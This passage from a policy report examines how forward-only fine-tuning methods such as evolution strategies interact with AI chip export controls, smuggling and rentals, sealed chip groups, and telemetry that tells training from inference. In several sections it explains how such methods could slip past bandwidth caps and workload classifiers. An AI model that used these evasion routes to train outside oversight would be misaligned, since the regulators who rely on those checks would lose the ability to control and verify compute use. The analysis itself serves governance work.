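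*StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 32 H20s in one data centre and H800s in another. The H20s generated rollouts for a model with 7 billion weights, and the H800s trained it. For the same hardware cost, the system processed 1.23 to 1.31 times as many rollouts as one that used only H800s.

The two data centres needed only a modest connection because rollouts are small and the training chips send the weights just once per update. Zhong and colleagues report that sending a 72-billion-weight model over their 10 GB per second link took less than ten seconds, under 2% of the time for each update. At 16 bits per weight it should take at least 14 seconds, so they may have sent the weights in a more compact form, but even 14 seconds would be a small share of each update. The generation chips also don't need to wait for the newest weights. In a test on a 32-billion-weight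 model, the reward rose almost as it normally would even with rollouts from weights one update old. Because the transfer takes so little time, ES would gain little here by sending seeds and scores instead of weights.

The best chip for rollouts depends on the task. An agent that takes dozens of turns must read the result of each action, so it spends more of its time processing text it did not write. Gao and colleagues compared a set of six H20s with a set of two H800s that cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long answers and few turns, the H20s took 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

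In a larger test, Gao and colleagues kept the training chips the same and compared three sets of generation chips that cost nearly the same. A mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s. The H20's advantage in generating rollouts may therefore shrink as developers train more agents, although H20s would still be useful to a company that can't buy H800s.

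Split systems are in commercial use. Gao's team, which includes researchers at Alibaba, trained a model with hundreds of billions of weights for Qoder, a coding product, on more than 3,000 GPUs for a week. Five GPUs generated rollouts for every one that trained, and the training GPUs still had to wait for rollouts, at times for 62% of an iteration. Most of the GPUs in a large fine-tuning run can therefore be used for inference, though the ratio does not establish that the generation chips in this run were H20s.

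Developers run rollout generation and training on separate chips even when all their chips are the same. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes using 512 H200s, half for each task, to train a 397-billion-weight model to operate a computer. A run of 1,000 updates took about five days, or 61,440 GPU-hours.

Chinese accelerators can also generate rollouts. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads* describes a system that divides rollouts between H800s and two types of weaker chip. One is the BI-V150, a Chinese GPU with a tenth of the H800's arithmetic speed and about a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Since it costs $0.22 an hour and the H800 costs $2.00, it provides more than twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar. The system sends it large batches of short texts and leaves the longest texts to chips with more bandwidth.

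All the training runs described in this section used backpropagation rather than ES or a zeroth-order method. The published cases show no sign that engineers needed forward-only fine-tuning to get around the limits of their chips. However, a company could be using it without publishing it, and ES for models with billions of weights is so recent that companies have had little time to adopt it.

### Rented, smuggled and domestic chips

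According to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot, Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly moved training jobs to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. They rented powerful Nvidia GPUs from operators based outside China. Wccftech, citing the same newspaper, reports that Tencent gained access to Nvidia's newer B200 chips through the Japanese company Datasection, in contracts worth more than $1.2 billion.

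Some companies may also have carried their data abroad. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives, built models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to bring them back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. The November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts the largest rental arrangements, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to China and run on chips there.

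The best-known rental company is Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Thairath reports that it rents out Nvidia chips and operates data centres in countries including Malaysia and Indonesia. American and Singaporean officials have been examining whether it also diverted chips to China. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports gaps between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data-centre capacity it declared. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion.

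Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that a data-centre operator in Malaysia replaced Megaspeed with another customer without telling its lenders why. The case remains unresolved. Chinese customers could have rented Megaspeed's chips without anyone exporting them to China if the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, but sending any of them to China would have been smuggling.

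Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites experts who think illegal networks have moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of blocked chips into China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports suspected smuggling of servers worth billions of dollars. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

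Whether smugglers moved 100,000 chips or 500,000 matters a great deal for frontier pretraining but much less for fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, so a laboratory would need about 0.5% of the lower number for a similar run.

The same reasoning applies to legally obtained chips. China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States, but a few hundred or a few thousand are enough for most of the fine-tuning described here. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 licensed H200s, nearly 20 times as many as the *Qwen-CUA* run used. An overall shortage of computing power can still limit fine-tuning, because these companies also need chips to serve customers and pretrain new models.

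Smaller organisations have fewer options. Gupta and colleagues found in late 2024 that none of the American cloud providers they checked rented out H20s by the hour, and neither did Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent. Zhong and colleagues used a cloud-based H20 cluster a few months later, so the lack of rentals may have been temporary. A university without such access could still run LoRA on a few consumer graphics cards.

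### What companies leave out

Companies publish selectively. A chip designer gains from reporting a successful training run, and a developer that used smuggled chips has strong reasons not to name them. Technical reports seldom include failed runs, so if some companies tried to fine-tune large models on H20s and gave up, the public record would probably not show it.

Even detailed reports can be vague about hardware. Ant published the speed, memory and price of its chips but replaced their names with letters. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data, and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

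Costs are also hard to compare. The two hourly H800 prices used above differ by a factor of 2.6, and most published costs cover only the final run. A company may have spent much more on failed attempts, staff and software for an unfamiliar chip.

The published cases are strong evidence that backpropagation works on H20s and Ascend chips, since a few documented successes are enough to show this. They are weaker evidence that it works well for everyone who has these chips, partly because most involve large companies with skilled engineers and several kinds of hardware. None involves a developer whose only processors could not run a backward pass, the kind of developer with the most to gain from forward-only fine-tuning.

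## Which kinds of control still limit fine-tuning

How much a control limits fine-tuning depends first on the size of the job, and chip controls have never prevented small ones. Training a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on ten million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip with a TPP of 43 could do that in a month at 40% of its peak speed, if it had enough memory to hold the model. The H20's TPP is about 55 times as high, and ordinary gaming cards also far exceed 43, so no practical threshold could prevent such a job.

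Controls have more effect on post-training at frontier scale, such as the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, because a shortage of good chips makes such work slower and more expensive. The table shows how forward-only methods affect each kind of control, mainly for these larger runs. None of the policy arguments described below mentions forward-only fine-tuning, so the table's verdicts are inferences from how the methods work.

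| Control | Effect of forward-only methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed per chip | Unchanged for supervised fine-tuning, weaker for reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies (ES) skip the backward pass |
| Performance density | Matters slightly more | Many small chips can work together over slow links |
| Memory bandwidth | Matters more for reinforcement learning | ES spend nearly all their time generating text |
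| Memory capacity and high-bandwidth memory | Weaker, but LoRA has much the same effect | Neither method needs 16 bytes per weight |
| Interconnect and sealed groups | Much weaker | Groups need to exchange only seeds and scores |
| Total computing power | Mostly unchanged if the limit adds up all sites | Every forward pass still uses arithmetic |
| Conditions on use | Weaker where someone must recognise training from outside | The chips do the same work as in inference |
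| Model weights | Matters more | Anyone able to run a model may be able to change it |

### Limits on the chip itself

A limit on arithmetic speed slows every operation, regardless of the fine-tuning method. Two-point methods have usually needed more arithmetic than LoRA, so TPP limits restrict supervised forward-only fine-tuning at least as much as they restrict LoRA. In reinforcement learning, ES could do the same job as backpropagation with about a quarter of the arithmetic, if it learned as much from each token.

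Performance density limits do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, and ten chips just under that level match the arithmetic of one H200. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* makes the related argument that the 2022 rule underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Slow links between small chips make them poorly suited to full backpropagation but not to forward-only methods, so regulators have slightly more reason to keep the density limit.

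On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says the H20 has "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled", meaning its memory bandwidth. Limiting bandwidth would have little effect on supervised forward-only fine-tuning, which is seldom limited by memory speed, but would affect ES more.

A rule that halved the bandwidth of the eight-H20 server used in the earlier calculations would double the time ES takes. Generating a billion tokens in batches of 37 sequences, with 4,000 tokens of context each, would take 4.7 days instead of 2.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning with full backpropagation would take only about a fifth longer, 15.0 days instead of 12.6, because it spends most of its time on arithmetic. The owner could recover the lost speed by generating 128 sequences at once, since the server has enough memory for their caches. A bandwidth limit would therefore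 work better with a limit on memory capacity, or for tasks with very long answers, where the caches fill the memory sooner.

IFP proposes two ways to restrict chips like the H20. It says a control based on packaged high-bandwidth memory would reuse existing definitions, while a bandwidth threshold would be easier to update as the technology changes.

None of the chip controls described earlier limits a finished processor's memory capacity. Such a limit could make full fine-tuning with backpropagation harder, but it would leave a large gap even without forward-only methods, because LoRA needs little more memory than they do.

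The control on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need for their processors, took time to have an effect. IFP reports that the plans leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. A shortage of this memory would slow text generation more than the scoring of fixed texts. When scoring 2,000 tokens at a time, a chip uses each weight it reads for all of them. At the H20's arithmetic speed, reading the weights then takes only about 74 GB per second of memory bandwidth, although intermediate results add to this. Backpropagation on fixed texts reuses weights in much the same way, so forward-only methods barely change how well the control works.

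### Links between chips and sealed groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped limiting chips by interconnect speed in 2023. CSIS argues that the Bureau had relied too heavily on this limit, because manufacturers could understate a chip's interconnect speed or sell chips whose speed could be changed later. Later proposals would instead limit the links between groups of chips.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) credits this idea to a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, who called it a "Fixed Set". The chips in a set have fast links to each other, but their owner cannot easily connect them to other chips. The RAND report's title describes its mechanisms as ways to exempt chips that 3A090 and 4A090 would otherwise cover, so sealing the groups would be a condition for selling stronger chips. The Bureau had asked for comments on a similar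 sealed group of up to 256 chips in 2023. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, also lists fixed sets as a possible way to enforce export conditions, and would expand controls only for chips that lack such security features.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips with enough external bandwidth to carry text but not gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of chips training DeepSeek-R1 would exchange roughly 100 billion bytes per second with other groups, while a group of 72 chips answering customers would need about a million.

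Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small prototype with four A100s in two servers. Traffic between the servers averaged 2–3 gigabytes per second during fine-tuning and about 10 kilobytes per second during text generation. Image generation used up to 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow all the inference they tested and make the training jobs impractically slow. A training method that synchronised the servers only once every 500 steps cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its traffic was still easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

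Forward-only methods weaken bandwidth limits far more than LoRA does. At 1 megabyte per second, sending a full gradient for a 70-billion-weight model takes 39 hours, and sending a LoRA gradient takes about nine minutes. Forward-only methods can send just a seed and a score, which take up less than 20 bytes. A limit loose enough to let customers' text through cannot block so little data by volume alone, so separate groups could in principle fine-tune a model together.

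Many fine-tuning jobs would fit within one sealed group. A group of 128 H20s could run LoRA on a billion tokens in about ten hours. Its 12.3 terabytes of memory could also hold the 10.7 terabytes that full backpropagation with Adam would need for DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model, not counting intermediate results. Even the reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero would take about 23 days on a group of 256 H800s, if speed were proportional to the number of chips.

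A regulator could make the groups smaller. At 16 bits, the DeepSeek model fits on 14 H20s, while full backpropagation with Adam needs at least 112, so a group of 16 could run the model but not train it that way. Forward-only fine-tuning would still fit, because it needs little more memory than inference, and LoRA probably would too. A group small enough to prevent all fine-tuning would also be too small for customers to run the model.

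These proposals would mostly leave some fine-tuning possible. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want to limit dangerous large-scale training while allowing inference and "smaller-scale training". Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and note that later agreements may need to cover inference or post-training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the limit they propose may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, and that it does not prevent training inside a group.

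Forward-only methods would extend this exception from jobs that fit inside one group to jobs split across many groups. There is little evidence that they would work well at that scale, since the published reasoning experiments stop at models with 14 billion weights.

Low-communication pretraining is a separate threat to these limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have pretrained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents, and cites a warning that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable". Those runs were far below frontier scale, so sealed groups could still slow the largest pretraining runs considerably.

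### Total computing power in one place

A limit on total computing power applies to both forward and backward passes. The November 2026 threshold is too high to restrict most fine-tuning. A customer with 757 H200s, just under the limit, could fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 30 billion tokens in about eight hours using only forward passes. The same chips could repeat the reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero in about eight days, assuming an H200 is at least as fast as an H800.

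The threshold would start to matter for post-training runs as large as pretraining. If ES learned as much per token as ordinary reinforcement learning, those chips could finish a run the size of Llama 3 70B's pretraining in about two months instead of eight, though the run would still need hundreds of them.

Forward-only methods depend less on where those chips are than full backpropagation does. A limit applied to each building separately would therefore become somewhat less effective, while a limit on the total computing power supplied to one customer would not. This makes the uncertain parts of the November rule more important, especially what counts as a linked data centre and whether several customers share one allowance.

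Regulators could also count operations on the chip itself. Ansari describes proposals for secure meters that would do this, and a meter would not need to tell training from inference. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

### Telling training from inference

Several AI laws and codes impose duties on training, including the EU AI Act, whose threshold is 10²⁵ training operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the Act with the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of their training-compute thresholds imposes a duty on inference. US export rules are less exposed to this problem because the conditions on cloud services for licensed chips and the November 2026 rule each mention both training and running models.

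Whoever enforces a rule that allows inference but restricts training has to tell the two apart. A company that rents out whole servers may see only power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari reports that classifiers using such measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, in tests where users were not trying to disguise their work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) also classify workloads from chip measurements. They treat the backward pass's extra energy use as a basic sign of training, but do not test forward-only fine-tuning.

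Forward-only fine-tuning has no backward pass. When it runs as ordinary requests to a serving program, as in Li and Ding's Infer-ZO, hardware measurements may show only a busy inference service. The fine-tuning differs from ordinary inference in the purpose of the requests and in what happens to the results.

A company that runs the serving program itself has better records:

- **Request logs.** Fine-tuning usually scores the same set of examples many times with slightly different weights. Most customers send new text and want an answer.
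- **Model and adapter histories.** A fine-tuning run produces a series of related changes, each based on earlier results. A model that only serves customers stays the same between announced updates.
- **Fingerprints of the weights.** A digital fingerprint taken before and after a period of use shows whether the stored weights have changed. It must also cover any adapters loaded beside them.

The first two kinds of record can mislead because testers also score the same examples repeatedly, and a cloud provider may host thousands of adapters that its customers trained elsewhere. Fingerprints show that a model changed but not where or how someone changed it. For international agreements, Scher and Thiergart suggest interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. These checks do not depend on a backward pass, but they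 require far more access than a cloud provider or inspector normally has.

Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects ordinary users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does. The identity and purpose of customers who send huge numbers of small requests are also harder to check than those of a few customers who rent large clusters for months.

Analysts had other reasons to doubt the boundary between training and inference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unanswered research questions how to reliably classify training and inference, and which chip specifications best indicate that a chip suits one or the other. Ansari writes that the distinction "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as inference adds more to a model's abilities and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

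A rule could define training as any process that changes a model's weights or produces a new adapter, regardless of the computation used. Forward-only fine-tuning would then clearly count as training, and a company could no longer argue that it had only run inference. An inspector would still have to detect the fine-tuning.

### Controls on model weights

Forward-only fine-tuning makes access to the weights more valuable, because whoever holds them can fine-tune the model with little beyond the hardware that runs it. This strengthens the case for keeping the most capable unpublished models secure. The United States no longer has a specific export classification for such weights, because the Bureau removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026.

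A control on unpublished weights cannot restrict models that anyone can already download. Somala argues that publishing a model better than anything Chinese developers have amounts to transferring technology to China. He wants the US government to weigh that loss against what American companies gain from open models. Forward-only methods strengthen his argument slightly because they may let people adapt a published model on hardware that cannot run backpropagation, though most users could use LoRA instead.

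Any new control would also have to cover changes to a model. A company that fine-tunes a published model may produce only a small adapter, and a rule written for complete models might not apply to it. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model. Ansari notes that controls outside the model, such as a cloud platform's access limits, can survive fine-tuning. These outside controls cannot protect a model that someone runs on their own chips.

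### Should inference chips have their own limits?

Somala argues for restricting inference chips partly because they stay useful for a long time. Older chips soon become uncompetitive for training, but he estimates that a chip one generation old might still deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. Delaying controls on inference chips therefore has longer-lasting effects, because buyers can keep using whatever they import in the meantime. This long useful life also limits what a new threshold could achieve, since it would not remove the H20s and older chips already in China.

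In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht defends the older distinction between training and inference chips. He argues that an adversary with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, which makes the H20 "a chip for deployment, not development". In his view, earlier US policy aimed to stop China from building frontier AI without holding back its wider growth. He thinks a ban on inference chips would signal that this aim had changed.

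Forward-only fine-tuning weakens the second half of Leicht's phrase more than his main claim. An H20 owner can develop an existing model further with or without this method, but still needs a strong pretrained model to start from. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for Leicht's distinction, because H20s can already generate rollouts for a smaller number of training chips.

A new bandwidth threshold would slow this work, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial use of AI in China. Whether that is a drawback or a benefit depends on the policy's aim, the main point on which Leicht and Somala disagree. Forward-only methods only modestly strengthen the case for the threshold, because it would do little to stop small fine-tuning jobs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that controls on chips and other hardware alone will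 not stop China from developing advanced AI further.

### The case that the premise fails

If evolution strategies work as well on large models as they have on small ones, a shortage of training chips would no longer prevent large-scale reinforcement learning. Eight H20s could generate a billion tokens in about 1.8 days in batches of 128, with 4,000 tokens of context, at 80% of their maximum speed. Eight H200s, which have more than six times the arithmetic speed, would take about 2.2 days to generate the same number of tokens and learn from them using larger batches and full backpropagation.

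ES could also use scattered chips. Somala cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many of China's supposed 10,000-GPU clusters are disconnected chips in different places. Somala thinks they are poorly suited to training frontier models but useful for inference. With ES, sites that can each hold the whole model could share a reinforcement-learning run while exchanging almost no data. If post-training provides a growing share of a model's ability, developers would then be able to use inference capacity to improve models.

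The comparison between H20s and H200s assumes that a model learns as much from each token with ES as with backpropagation. So far, the best evidence for this comes from a narrow arithmetic puzzle and models of up to 8 billion weights. The owner of the H200s could also switch to ES and finish in about 0.7 days, so the better chip would keep a considerable advantage. Split reinforcement learning can already use scattered H20s, so ES would add less. The case for ES is strongest for a developer that has many inference chips and almost no access to training chips, and large Chinese companies are not in that position.

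### The case that forward-only methods change little

The opposing argument is that Chinese companies already have chips that can run both LoRA and full backpropagation, so the premise that separating training chips from inference chips limits model modification was already false for small changes and weak for large companies that wanted bigger ones. The H200 weakens it further, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that chip as well suited to both large-scale training and inference. Forward-only methods also need high arithmetic throughput, which the H20 lacks.

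This argument holds for the chips on sale now, but future controls may rely on chips that make backpropagation difficult. Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early to help verify an international agreement. If such a chip accepted altered weights or adapters, forward-only fine-tuning could get around its restriction on training where LoRA could not. The same is true of a plan that seals chips into small groups to keep them from training a model together. The designers of an inference-only chip would therefore have to test forward-only methods on it before treating it as unable to train.
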